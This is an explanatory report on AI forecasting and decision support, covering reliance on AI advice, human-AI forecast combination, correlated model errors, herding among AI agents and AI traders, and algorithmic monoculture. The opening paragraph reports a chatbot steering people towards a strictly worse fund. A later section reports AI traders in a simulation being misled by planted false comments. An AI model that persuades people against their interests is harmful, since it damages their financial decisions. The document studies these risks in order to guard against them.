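*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot had just as much influence when participants were told that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund had less influence.

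### Why longer explanations persuade

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared how confident language models were in their answers with how confident people were in those answers after reading the models' explanations. The models' confidence matched the accuracy of the answers much better than people's confidence did. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

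This is probably because people treat length as a sign of effort. A colleague who writes five pages of analysis has probably spent a day on the problem, but a language model can produce five pages in a minute, as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. The hospital could limit the effect by showing managers the probability and the system's past calibration first, and the explanation only when they want to check a particular claim.

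### Ignoring good advice

Older research found that people usually take too little advice. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, although averaging the two opinions would have been more accurate. In the table above, when errors are independent, giving the AI forecast a weight of one third is exactly as inaccurate as adopting it outright.

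People make this mistake with artificial advisers too. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026), Zonca, Giampino and colleagues gave 89 people a visual task and seven artificial advisers of varying quality, then compared their use of the advice with a mathematical ideal. Participants relied more on better advisers but still fell short of the ideal. The University of Milano-Bicocca's summary of the research, *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), says that people gave too much weight to their own judgement even when they knew how good they and the adviser were. The shortfall was especially large with the best advisers. People seemed to accept that the adviser was better on average, but not that it was better in the case in front of them.

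*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, a 2025 paper on lie detection, suggests that people also wrongly dismiss an AI system when it is confident that someone is lying. People might similarly resist a forecast of serious trouble, although a warning about hospital beds is very different from an accusation against a person.

The results may conflict partly because people saw the advice at different points. Studies that calculate a weight on advice need a first estimate, so participants give their own answer before they see the advice. In the film experiments, participants could read the AI's answer before they had thought of their own. They also knew little about the subject, whereas most people trust their own eyes in a visual task. If these differences explain the results, an experienced doctor is more likely to ignore the forecast, and a new administrator is more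 likely to follow it without question.

Asking staff how much they trust the system won't show who has which problem. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but they made much the same decisions about donating to charity whether they had AI advice, human advice or none. By contrast, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova found in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (2026) that advice changed people's guesses regardless of how good they believed it was. The hospital therefore has to compare staff's estimates before and after they see the forecast.

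### Whether people and AI forecast better together

In the largest experiment on forecasting itself, AI assistants made people's forecasts more accurate. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as a share index and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea. One group used an assistant told to follow the methods of superforecasters, and a second used one told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts. Compared with the control group, average errors were 24% lower in the first group and 28% lower in the second.

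Surprisingly, the bad assistant helped as much as the good one, even though its own forecasts were worse on all six questions. For example, its forecast of migrant arrivals was 471% too high, while the good assistant's was 20% too high. One question explains much of this result. It was about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, which some participants may have confused with the price of Bitcoin. The bad assistant's answers were so high that they happened to move participants' forecasts in the right direction. Without that question, errors fell by 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one. The researchers decided to remove the question only after seeing the data, so this result is less certain.

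Every group had some kind of chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done alone. It also provides little evidence about whether they improved on the assistant's own forecasts. The model dates from November 2023, and current systems are much better. Some earlier evidence supports combining people and machines. Schoenegger and colleagues mention a system from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, run by the American intelligence research agency IARPA, that used statistical models older than modern chatbots and beat a human-only baseline.

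Adding human judgement can also make a forecast worse. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) gave language models, 346 managers and three investors the same information about 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and asked which would raise the most. The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the final results. The best investor's ranking reached 0.45. Combining the two rankings gave 0.67, which was worse than the model alone.

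This was a calculation after the event, so it doesn't show what would happen if an investor worked with the model and questioned its reasoning. It also gave the investor too much influence. If the researchers simply averaged the two rankings, the figures imply a correlation of about 0.58 between them. The best combination would then have given the investor's ranking less than a tenth of the weight, and would have been hardly better than the model alone. This fits the earlier formula, since the investor was less accurate and had no information of his own to add.

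There seem to be no randomised trials with professional forecasters or officials, but hurricane forecasting provides a record of how professionals perform. In 2025, the US National Hurricane Center used AI models in its live forecasts for the first time. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that the centre's official forecasts of where Atlantic storms would go beat most models, but that Google DeepMind's model was slightly better 12 to 72 hours ahead. Local 10, a Miami television station, reports in *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) that DeepMind's model also beat most of the official forecasts of storm strength. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the model beat the official track forecasts again in 2026, at least up to 6 September.

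Whenever the model's forecast arrived in time, the forecasters could have matched it by copying it. Their slightly larger errors therefore suggest that they gave it too little weight, at least for storm tracks. But AI models were new to the centre in 2025, and some weren't always available in time. Cangialosi and colleagues also found that the forecasters were better than the models at predicting when a storm would strengthen rapidly. Rapid strengthening is especially dangerous, and people may be right to overrule a model in such cases even if it is better on average.

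More accurate forecasts don't always lead to better results. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reviews studies of businesses that forecast demand for their products. In one, AI support made the forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell, possibly because shops ran out of stock more often. In a large field experiment in retail, human input improved the accuracy of long-range forecasts in stable conditions.

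### What "a human makes the final decision" is worth

Many organisations promise that a person will make the final decision. At a conference described by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), the former homeland security official Juliette Kayyem said she wanted predictions to take her up to the point of decision, with "meaningful human judgment and human responsibility" before anyone acts. The judgment has to be meaningful because a person who approves every forecast doesn't prevent any mistakes.

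Suppose the AI forecast falls on the wrong side of the 20% threshold in 20 of 200 weeks, and the manager overrides it four times. Even if she is right every time, 16 of the 20 mistakes remain. If she is right only twice, she corrects two mistakes and adds two new ones, so her review may achieve nothing. Rare overrides aren't necessarily a sign of overreliance, since a very accurate system needs few corrections. But without a record of the overrides and the reasons for them, the authority can't tell a careful manager from one who approves forecasts without checking them.

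Blame can make the problem worse. A manager who wrongly overrides the system has to explain herself, but if she makes the same mistake by following it, she can blame the system. Following a forecast she thinks is wrong may therefore be safer for her career. The authority can reduce this pressure by asking for a short written reason whenever the forecast is close to the threshold, whether she follows it or not. It should also name who is responsible for choosing the system and setting the threshold, because a manager on duty can't be expected to answer for either.

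Human review is also less useful if the reviewers lose their skill. Someone who always starts from the AI forecast gets little practice in finding base rates or weighing evidence, and never learns how good their own estimate would have been. In the earlier example with independent errors, suppose the doctor's error variance doubles after several years of relying on the system. The best weight on the AI forecast then rises from 0.67 to 0.80, and so does the squared error of the combined forecast. If the system failed during a bad winter, the hospital would also have to rely on the doctor's less accurate forecasts alone.

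There seems to be little direct evidence on whether forecasters who use AI lose their own skill. The film experiments don't show this, because they measured people's answers on the spot. People with AI answered more accurately when they had money at stake, which suggests that they could still judge for themselves but weren't doing so without the incentive. Loss of skill would be harder to fix, since a reward can't restore it.

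### Which remedies work

Rewarding accuracy is the remedy for overreliance with the best evidence. In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one. In the experiment that reminded them of this before every question, these participants asked for AI advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without the reward, and their accuracy was 16% instead of 11%. They also said "I don't know" more often, but only for 8% of questions, compared with 41% among people with the same reward but no AI.

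These figures imply that people with AI lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, while people without it lost about 3 cents. So the rewards helped but fell far short of solving the problem. Larger rewards might do more. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on automated aids when they were held accountable for their accuracy. A hospital could score its managers' own estimates every few months and discuss the results with them, but it shouldn't reward them for agreeing with the system.

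Showing people the system's track record seems to have less effect than one might expect. Zonca's participants underused good advice even when they knew how good it was. Bregolin and colleagues found that people's beliefs about the quality of advice made no difference to its influence. The authority could instead use the track record to set a fixed weight for the system, such as two-thirds, and have a spreadsheet do the calculation. People would then not have to turn the track record into a weight themselves, which they seem to do badly, but this works only if the fixed weight is roughly right.

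Recording your own estimate before seeing the forecast takes almost no effort, and you need that estimate to calculate the weight you put on advice. It is less clear whether recording it improves forecasts. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) followed 78 people in 26 teams, 14 of which could use a language model. Some users adopted the model's answer, some used it to check a guess they had already made, and others reasoned back and forth with it. But people chose their own approach, and that choice was closely linked to the skills and knowledge they brought to the task, so the study can't show that guessing first makes anyone more accurate. Guessing first could even make people stubborn, like those who moved only a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate. This is another reason to use a formula to combine your estimate with the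 forecast.

There is almost no direct evidence that logging overrides or keeping people in practice helps, but both take little effort. A useful log contains the manager's first estimate, the AI forecast, the final number, the action and the reason for any change. After 50 or so overrides, the authority can compare the manager's Brier score in those weeks with the system's. If she does worse, it can limit overrides to the kinds of reason that have worked, such as news that arrived after the forecast. To stay in practice, managers could make the forecast without AI one week in four and see the system's number only after committing to their own. If the system is better, the authority can still base its decision on the AI forecast in those weeks, so the practice needn't reduce accuracy.

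### When to let the AI forecast stand

It can be best to use the AI forecast unchanged when the system makes clearly smaller errors than the person on the same kind of question and the person has no important information that the system lacks. Csaszar and colleagues describe an "augmentation trap", in which an organisation adds a human check to a better forecast and makes it worse. For a routine question with good data and thousands of past outcomes, such as the number of admissions tomorrow, a manager who adjusts the forecast on intuition may make it less accurate.

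The balance can also change over time. Schoenegger and colleagues point to chess, where people were much stronger than computers before 1994, were useful partners to them for about ten years, and were much weaker after that. If forecasting follows the same path, human corrections that improve forecasts today will make them worse in a few years. The authority should therefore recalculate the best weight from time to time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues for combining superforecasters with AI, but the company has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

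The system also has to be better at the part of the forecast that affects the decision. In the Kickstarter test, the managers' combined ranking of all 30 projects was poor, with a correlation of only 0.19 with the results. But the five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much money as the five most successful ones, and the top five from several of the best language models raised about the same. The best investor's five choices raised only 50% as much as the most successful five. Someone who wanted to back five projects would have lost little by asking the managers, even though the best model was far better at ranking the full set.

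Even when people leave the forecast unadjusted, they still write the question, provide local information, set the threshold and take responsibility for the result. A ward manager who knows of coming resignations can add them to the question and run the forecast again instead of adjusting the 12% herself. She can then check whether the size of the change is plausible. The authority should also list in advance the situations in which a named person may overrule the system, such as an error in the data or a wave of infections larger than any in its records.

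The authority in the example has no record of how the system's forecasts compare with its doctor's, and the doctor may have noticed something on the wards that isn't in any report. The authority should ask her why she estimates 40% and give that information to the system. If there is no time for that, it should use the plain average of the two estimates, which is 26%, and open the beds.

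## Herding when forecasters and users rely on similar models

The authority's AI forecaster gave 12% and its doctor gave 40%. Suppose the authority asks two more AI forecasters and they answer 10% and 14%. If all three systems learned from similar text and read the same infection report, they may have made the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence for keeping the beds closed than three independent forecasts would be.

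Herding happens when forecasters or users converge because they copy one another or rely on the same source. Their agreement is then weak evidence that a forecast is right, because they may share the same errors. Acting alike can also do harm even when the forecast is right, for example when every hospital in a region tries to hire the same agency nurses.

### What agreement is worth

Averaging forecasts helps only as far as they differ. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an old identity to show this. If the forecasts are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, their average is *m* and the outcome is *o* (1 or 0), then:

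(*m* − *o*)² = average of (*pᵢ* − *o*)² − average of (*pᵢ* − *m*)²

The last term is the variance of the forecasts. Whatever the outcome, the average forecast's Brier score is better than the average of the individual forecasts' scores by exactly that variance. For forecasts of 10%, 12% and 14%, the gain is about 0.0003, which is too small to matter. For 5%, 12% and 40%, it is about 0.023, or two-thirds of the gap between superforecasters and the general public on ForecastBench.

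A careless forecaster adds disagreement but also raises the average error, so disagreement has no value in itself. Averaging in a second forecaster beats using the first alone only if the second's Brier score is worse by less than half the average squared difference between their forecasts. The second's score can be up to 0.02 worse if the two typically differ by 20 percentage points, but only 0.0008 worse if they differ by 4.

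Another way to express the problem is the effective number of forecasters. If *N* equally accurate forecasters make errors that have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

effective number = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

| Forecasters | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.25 |
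| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

At a correlation of 0.7, a thousand forecasters are worth hardly more than ten, because the limit is 1 ÷ *r*.

Correlation between the AI forecasters' errors can decide whether the beds open. Suppose, as before, that the doctor's error variance is twice that of one AI forecaster and that her errors are independent of the AI's. With one AI forecast of 12%, the best combined estimate was about 21%, just above the 20% threshold. If the three AI forecasters' errors were independent of each other too, their average would get more weight and the estimate would fall to 16%, so the beds should stay closed. With a correlation of 0.7, the two extra forecasts lower the estimate only from about 21% to 20%, exactly at the threshold.

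### How similar AI forecasters' errors are

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had already closed. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 without 154 questions whose answers the models probably knew from training. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise". The formula gives them an effective number of 1.18, a little lower than the paper's 1.3.

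The headline finding is weaker than it looks, because Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all forecasters face the same outcome. Every forecaster's error is therefore negative or zero when an event happens, and positive or zero when it doesn't. If two programs independently pick a random number between 0% and 100% for each question, and half of the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.75.

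Good forecasters' errors can be even more correlated. If every event has a true chance of 20%, and two forecasters independently miss that figure by about 10 points, their errors against the outcomes correlate at 0.94. Most of each error is luck that no forecaster could avoid, but averaging the two forecasts would still halve the variance of the avoidable part.

Spiro compares the 0.77 with a typical correlation of 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters, taken from a paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), an early version of that research, uses numerical estimates, such as temperatures and distances, and economists' forecasts of economic indicators. Errors in these don't contain the large shared jump between 0 and 1, so the human figure is probably not comparable. A fair test would use the correlation between individual human forecasters on the same 568 questions,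 which Spiro doesn't report.

Spiro's other figures also suggest that the three models were not similar enough to treat as a single oracle. The correlations, together with the models' Brier scores and average errors, imply that any two models' forecasts typically differed by 25 to 30 points. By the averaging identity, the mean of the three forecasts would have had a Brier score of about 0.150, better than the 0.161 of Claude, the best single model.

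They would still have kept the errors that all three models share. All three gave probabilities that were 7 to 14 points too high on average, and their mean was about 11 points too high. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) also found a tilt towards "yes" in language models, though its strength varied by model. Recalibration can remove a tilt that every model has, which averaging leaves in place.

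Multiple-choice questions avoid some of the problem with yes-or-no outcomes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one set of results, the models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A second forecast bought from another company may therefore repeat the errors in the first.

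Asking different models seems better than asking the same model again. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) recorded which quiz questions four small models got wrong. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated runs of one model and 0.40 for different models. Hard questions raise both figures because all models tend to miss them, but the difference is still informative because the questions were the same. At these correlations, ten forecasters using different models are equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters, compared with 1.4 if they all use the same model.

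Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to preference training, which teaches a model to give the kind of answer that people or other models have rated highly. After this training, the correlation between runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. This is good evidence that preference training can make a model's answers more uniform. But the questions were about common misconceptions, so the results may exaggerate shared errors, and none were about the future.

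A test closer to forecasting used three models to decide how prediction-market questions had turned out. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that each model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have raised that to about 91%, but the actual improvement was smaller. The most similar pair, DeepSeek and Llama, had an error correlation of 0.69. When one model failed, the others often failed for the same reason, usually because the articles they found were ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

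Forecasters can make the same errors because they share information, even when their models work differently. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated*, show mathematically that human judges' opinions correlate largely because the pieces of evidence they rely on are correlated. Two very different AI forecasters that read the same wrong staffing report will probably both be wrong. For the authority, a forecaster with different information may be more useful than one with a different design.

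### Whether the errors spread to people

Shared errors would be more dangerous if human forecasters absorbed them, because people could no longer catch the mistakes. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The human crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but both were also moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro detected no influence from the models.

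This is almost no evidence that people are resisting AI influence. If the real effect were as large as the one observed, the test would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The crowd moved an estimated extra 0.2 points for every 10 points between it and the models, with a plausible range from −0.3 to 0.7. The "after" forecasts were also the first recorded from February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old and few forecasters can have relied on it. The model forecasts came from 2025 systems, which nobody could have consulted at the time.

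Spiro also found that people and models may have shared errors from the start. Before ChatGPT, the crowd tended to overestimate the chance of "yes" on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Technology was the clearest case, with both 25 points too high. This similarity disappeared after ChatGPT, but with five topics and few questions in each, that change could easily be chance. If the models learned these errors from what people write, asking a person who reads the same news is only a partly independent check.

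### When forecasters copy one another

So far, the forecasters have made similar errors without seeing one another's answers. When they do see them, even good evidence can get lost.

Suppose hospitals announce one after another whether they expect a bad week or a quiet one. Both kinds of week are equally likely, and each hospital has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. The first hospital follows its evidence. The second also follows its own evidence, even when that conflicts with the first announcement and leaves it undecided.

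Suppose the first two hospitals have announced a quiet week, and the third hospital's evidence points to a bad one. Two pieces of evidence outweigh one, so the third hospital sensibly announces a quiet week as well. The fourth hospital can't learn anything about the third's evidence from that announcement, so it is in the same position. Every later hospital also announces a quiet week, regardless of its own evidence. Economists call this an information cascade.

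The first two hospitals are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. When they disagree, the next two hospitals start afresh. In a long line of hospitals, about 16% of cascades settle on the wrong answer (9 ÷ (49 + 9)), and adding more hospitals doesn't lower that rate. If 15 hospitals shared their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong 5% of the time.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that AI systems are prone to something similar. The researchers gave about 168,000 AI agents, built on 13 models, a list of 48 newly written songs. Each agent chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Some agents did not know what others had chosen. Others saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, and some of these saw the list sorted by popularity.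 For each model, the researchers ran eight separate populations of 720 agents under each form of influence.

Seeing earlier agents' choices changed the results for all 13 models. Populations of the same model, starting from the same songs, ended up with different favourites depending on what the first few agents happened to like. When the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who judged it independently did. This was true for all 13 models.

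The researchers compared the results with a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. When the list was sorted, the models' recommendations departed from independent judgement about four times as far as people's choices did, and when the counts were visible but the order was random, nine times as far. People's choices moved back towards the better-liked songs over time in 15 of 16 populations, but the models' recommendations did not consistently correct themselves. The comparison is rough because people listened to the music and the models only read lyrics.

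More capable models herded less. GPT-5 departed from independent judgement about as far as people did with a sorted list, while a small Gemma model departed more than eight times as far. The results probably overstate the danger from the best current systems, although even models with low herding scores didn't reliably correct early mistakes. The task, recommending songs, had no right answer, and nobody rewarded the agents for accuracy. An AI forecaster judged on its track record might be harder to sway, but this experiment didn't test that.

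### When AI forecasters read prices set by AI traders

AI forecasters can copy one another indirectly through market prices. On ForecastBench, most systems did no better than they would have by copying the market price, and some investors' AI agents now trade on the markets that supply such prices.

Suppose the market price implies a 30% chance of a severe flu wave. Many AI traders read the same optimistic article, which suggests 10%, and each averages that figure with the market's 30%. They forecast 20% and sell until the price matches. Each time they run again, they average the article's 10% with the new price, so their forecasts fall to 15%, then 12.5%, and so on towards 10%, even though no new information has arrived. A hospital whose own AI forecast is 10% may then mistake the market's agreement for confirmation.

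In a real market, a trader who recognizes that a price is too low can profit by buying, which pushes the price back up. How far the price recovers depends on how much money such traders have and how confident they are. This correction is likely to be weaker when more of the trading comes from systems with the same tendencies.

There is little direct evidence about this loop. The closest test is again by Begin and colleagues, who had ten copies of a small model trade on quiz answers. Each copy saw the current price before it bet, and copies that answered well had more money for later bets. The market's answers were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. The difference is within the margin of error, so trading had no clear effect on accuracy. Markets with 5, 20 or 40 copies did no better. A price set by many AI traders can therefore contain little more than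 one model's opinion, even if it looks like the judgement of a crowd.

### When a correct forecast leads everyone to act at once

Suppose ten hospitals each receive a correct forecast that they face a 40% risk of overload if they take no action. Opening surge beds would prevent half of the overloads, so each hospital expects to save 2 units for a cost of 1. But the region has enough agency nurses to staff the extra beds at only four hospitals. If all ten open beds and divide the nurses equally, each set of beds might prevent a fifth of the overloads instead of half. Each hospital would then save 0.8 units for a cost of 1, and the region would lose a net 2 units. If only four hospitals opened beds, the region would gain a net 4 units.

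The estimated effect of the beds is wrong because it assumes that nobody else will need the nurses, so a better forecast wouldn't fix the problem. Any user of a popular forecaster should ask how well the planned action would work if everyone else who sees the forecast did the same.

Acting on the same forecast also changes what happens when it is wrong. Suppose each forecaster fails to warn of one bad week in ten. If ten hospitals use ten independent forecasters, about one hospital is unprepared in a typical bad week, and its neighbours can take some of its patients. If they all use the same forecaster, all ten are prepared in nine bad weeks out of ten and none is prepared in the other. The average number of unprepared hospitals is the same, but when the shared forecaster fails, there is no prepared neighbour to take patients. A hospital can't detect this risk from its own record alone.

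### AI traders in financial markets

Concern about AI systems acting together is greatest for financial markets. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) describes warnings from regulators and economists that traders who use the same models and data will behave alike. It adds that AI could strengthen markets' tendency to overshoot, as traders buy in booms and sell in slumps.

The most direct test comes from Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They first asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 scenarios with different prices, trends and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and compared the rest. In what remained, more capable models traded more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

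Combining the models had limited benefits. The variance of one model's remaining behaviour was 0.021, and the average of an unlimited number of such models would still have a variance of 0.010. Averaging any number of them would therefore reduce the variance by no more than averaging about two independent traders.

The part that the researchers compared isn't necessarily error, since traders may have good reasons to respond to trends or analysts' views. The link with capability also needs caution because it comes from 21 overlapping pairs drawn from only seven models, though it agrees with Kim's result on quiz errors. It is also compatible with the song experiment, in which more capable models herded less, because models that are less inclined to copy others can still reach the same conclusion on their own.

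The researchers then built a simulated market in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had an accurate estimate of the asset's value, they all acted the same way, and adding more of them made prices follow the true value more closely, even after sudden jumps.

In the next simulation, every trader also received eight comments each round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. The estimate was still correct, but the traders largely believed the comments. With only AI traders in the market, the average gap between price and value rose to five to seven times the baseline. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% with ordinary, mixed comments to 42%, which is worse than chance.

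The simulation was a severe test because all the AI traders used one model and read the same false claims in every round, and the market had no informed investors to bet against them. Each condition had only three runs. The simulation shows how a failure could happen, but not how likely it is in a real market. It compared only three models, so it also doesn't establish that better models make markets riskier.

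In a more reassuring study, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2026) found that language models followed the crowd less in a trading game than finance professionals had in an earlier study. Each trader had some private information and could see what others had done, and the models relied mostly on their own information. Hansen and Lee note that earlier researchers expected AI trading to make behaviour more correlated.

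*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) also found that language models mostly kept prices near an asset's true value, whereas human traders in such experiments tend to create bubbles. But markets run by Mistral Large had a smaller bubble than human markets and a harder crash, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below the true value before the price recovered.

The two sets of results are compatible. In the Federal Reserve game, each trader received different private information, so the main danger was copying. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, all the traders had the same information and the same model, so they acted together without copying anyone. Real AI traders probably have some private data and a lot of public news in common. How much they use each will matter more than whether they are willing to follow a crowd, but outsiders know little about how much they use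 each.

### When every employer uses the same screen

In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that when firms converge on one hiring algorithm, they can end up worse off as a group, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. They call this convergence algorithmic monoculture.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is strong. Chance decides which firm chooses first. An algorithm ranks the strong applicant first 70% of the time, second 5% of the time and last 25% of the time. A human recruiter ranks the strong applicant first 50% of the time, second 25% of the time and last 25% of the time, so the algorithm is better at picking the strong applicant.

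If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its first two choices, which include the strong applicant 75% of the time. If the firms use separate recruiters whose errors are independent, the first firm hires the strong applicant 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter chooses the strong applicant from the remaining two 62.5% of the time. Overall, one of the two firms hires the strong applicant 81% of the time.

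Each firm is still better off using the algorithm, whatever the other does. If its rival uses a recruiter, switching to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of hiring the strong applicant from 41% to 53%. If its rival uses the algorithm, switching raises that chance from 34% to 37.5%. Both firms therefore switch, and both end up with 37.5%, less than the 41% they had when both used recruiters.

Applicants have more to lose than the firms do. If one screening system wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, every firm that uses it turns those people away. If five firms instead use independent screens that each reject 20% of good applicants, only about 1 in 3,000 is rejected by all five. Using different vendors helps only if their systems make different mistakes, and Kim's results suggest they often don't.

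The harm in the example depends on its numbers. If the algorithm never ranked the strong applicant last, the two firms would always find that person and monoculture would do no harm. The example also concerns a choice among scarce applicants. Two hospitals can use the same accurate forecast without competing for it, though they may compete for nurses.

### Ways to keep forecasts independent

The easiest remedy is for forecasters to write down their estimates before they see anyone else's. In the hospital cascade, this would preserve every hospital's evidence. Hospitals should also publish probabilities and reasons, not just "bad week" or "quiet week", so that others can tell whether a forecast contains new evidence. The song experiment supports working separately first. When agents couldn't see earlier choices, two halves of the same population reached almost identical results. But separate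 estimates don't help much if everyone gets theirs from the same model.

Hiding market prices from an AI forecaster ensures that a user who later averages its forecast with the price counts the price only once. This doesn't correct a price that AI traders have already distorted. To address that distortion, Begin and colleagues suggest that prediction markets monitor the effective number of traders and consider asking traders which models they use. Neither idea seems to have had a public trial.

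Mixing different models is better supported by evidence. Aitchison and colleagues tested five models on 113 Metaculus questions and looked for the best combination of five forecasts. On their scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The best combination contained two forecasts from a model trained specifically for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, although it was only the third-best model on its own. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other.

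The exact gains are uncertain because the researchers chose the best combination on the same 113 questions they used to score it, which inflates the result, and gave no margins of error. They also work for Mantic, which sells AI forecasts. The general lesson is more certain because it follows from the averaging identity.

Giving one model several personalities is a weaker substitute for using different models. When Begin and colleagues assigned roles such as sceptic and subject expert to ten copies of a model, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear change in accuracy. But Quantpedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals* reports that a share portfolio chosen by a large group of AI investor personalities had 92% of its holdings in common with one produced by a single plain request. Raising the randomness of a model's answers also makes its errors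 less alike, but at high settings the answers get worse.

A mixed group can be small. Mannes and colleagues studied about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. Averaging all of them gave errors 21% smaller than the typical economist's. Following whoever had done best in the previous period cut errors by 15%, and averaging a few of the recent best cut them by about 26%. People often don't see why averaging helps. In one of the studies, 67 of 96 people thought the average of five forecasts would be exactly as inaccurate as the typical forecaster. For a hospital, three or four good sources with different information will probably improve a forecast more than dozens of runs of the AI system at the top of a leaderboard. The sources could be an AI forecaster, an admissions model, a model of how the disease spreads and the doctor.

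The hospital can check this by using its own records to calculate, for each pair of sources, the average squared gap between their forecasts and the difference between their Brier scores. A paid source that almost always agrees with another isn't worth buying for its accuracy, though it may be useful as a backup.

Even when forecasts are independent, users can do harm by all acting at once. Ten hospitals with ten excellent forecasters, for instance, will all expect the same bad week. Someone has to limit or coordinate what they do. In the example with too few nurses, a regional office could send the available nurses to the four hospitals where they would prevent the most overloads. Asking hospitals to hire on different days would be simpler, but it would favour the hospitals that hired first and might delay help in an emergency.

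Stock exchanges can pause trading after a sharp fall, which gives people time to check the news. In the simulation with false comments, a pause would have helped only if the traders had used it to find a source that didn't repeat those comments. There seems to be little evidence yet on which limits work when AI systems make most of the trades. Hospitals have an easier task, because the number of nurses is known in advance and the region can agree before winter on who gets them.

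## When a forecast changes the event it predicts

The region's plan for sharing nurses takes the number of patients as given, but a public forecast can change that number. If the authority announces a high risk of overload, some people with minor complaints will see a pharmacist instead of going to hospital and others will avoid crowded places, so the overload may not happen. The same forecast emailed privately to the ward manager would not change the public's behaviour.

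Researchers call a forecast performative if it changes the probability of the event it predicts. A self-fulfilling forecast makes the event more likely, and a self-defeating one makes it less likely. Neither is good or bad in itself. For example, a warning that prevents an epidemic is useful, even though it will look wrong afterwards.

### Whether a published forecast can be right

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, he meant a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. His example was an invented bank that is sound but rumoured to be about to fail. Depositors hurry to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Anyone who believed the rumour can then point to the failure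 as proof.

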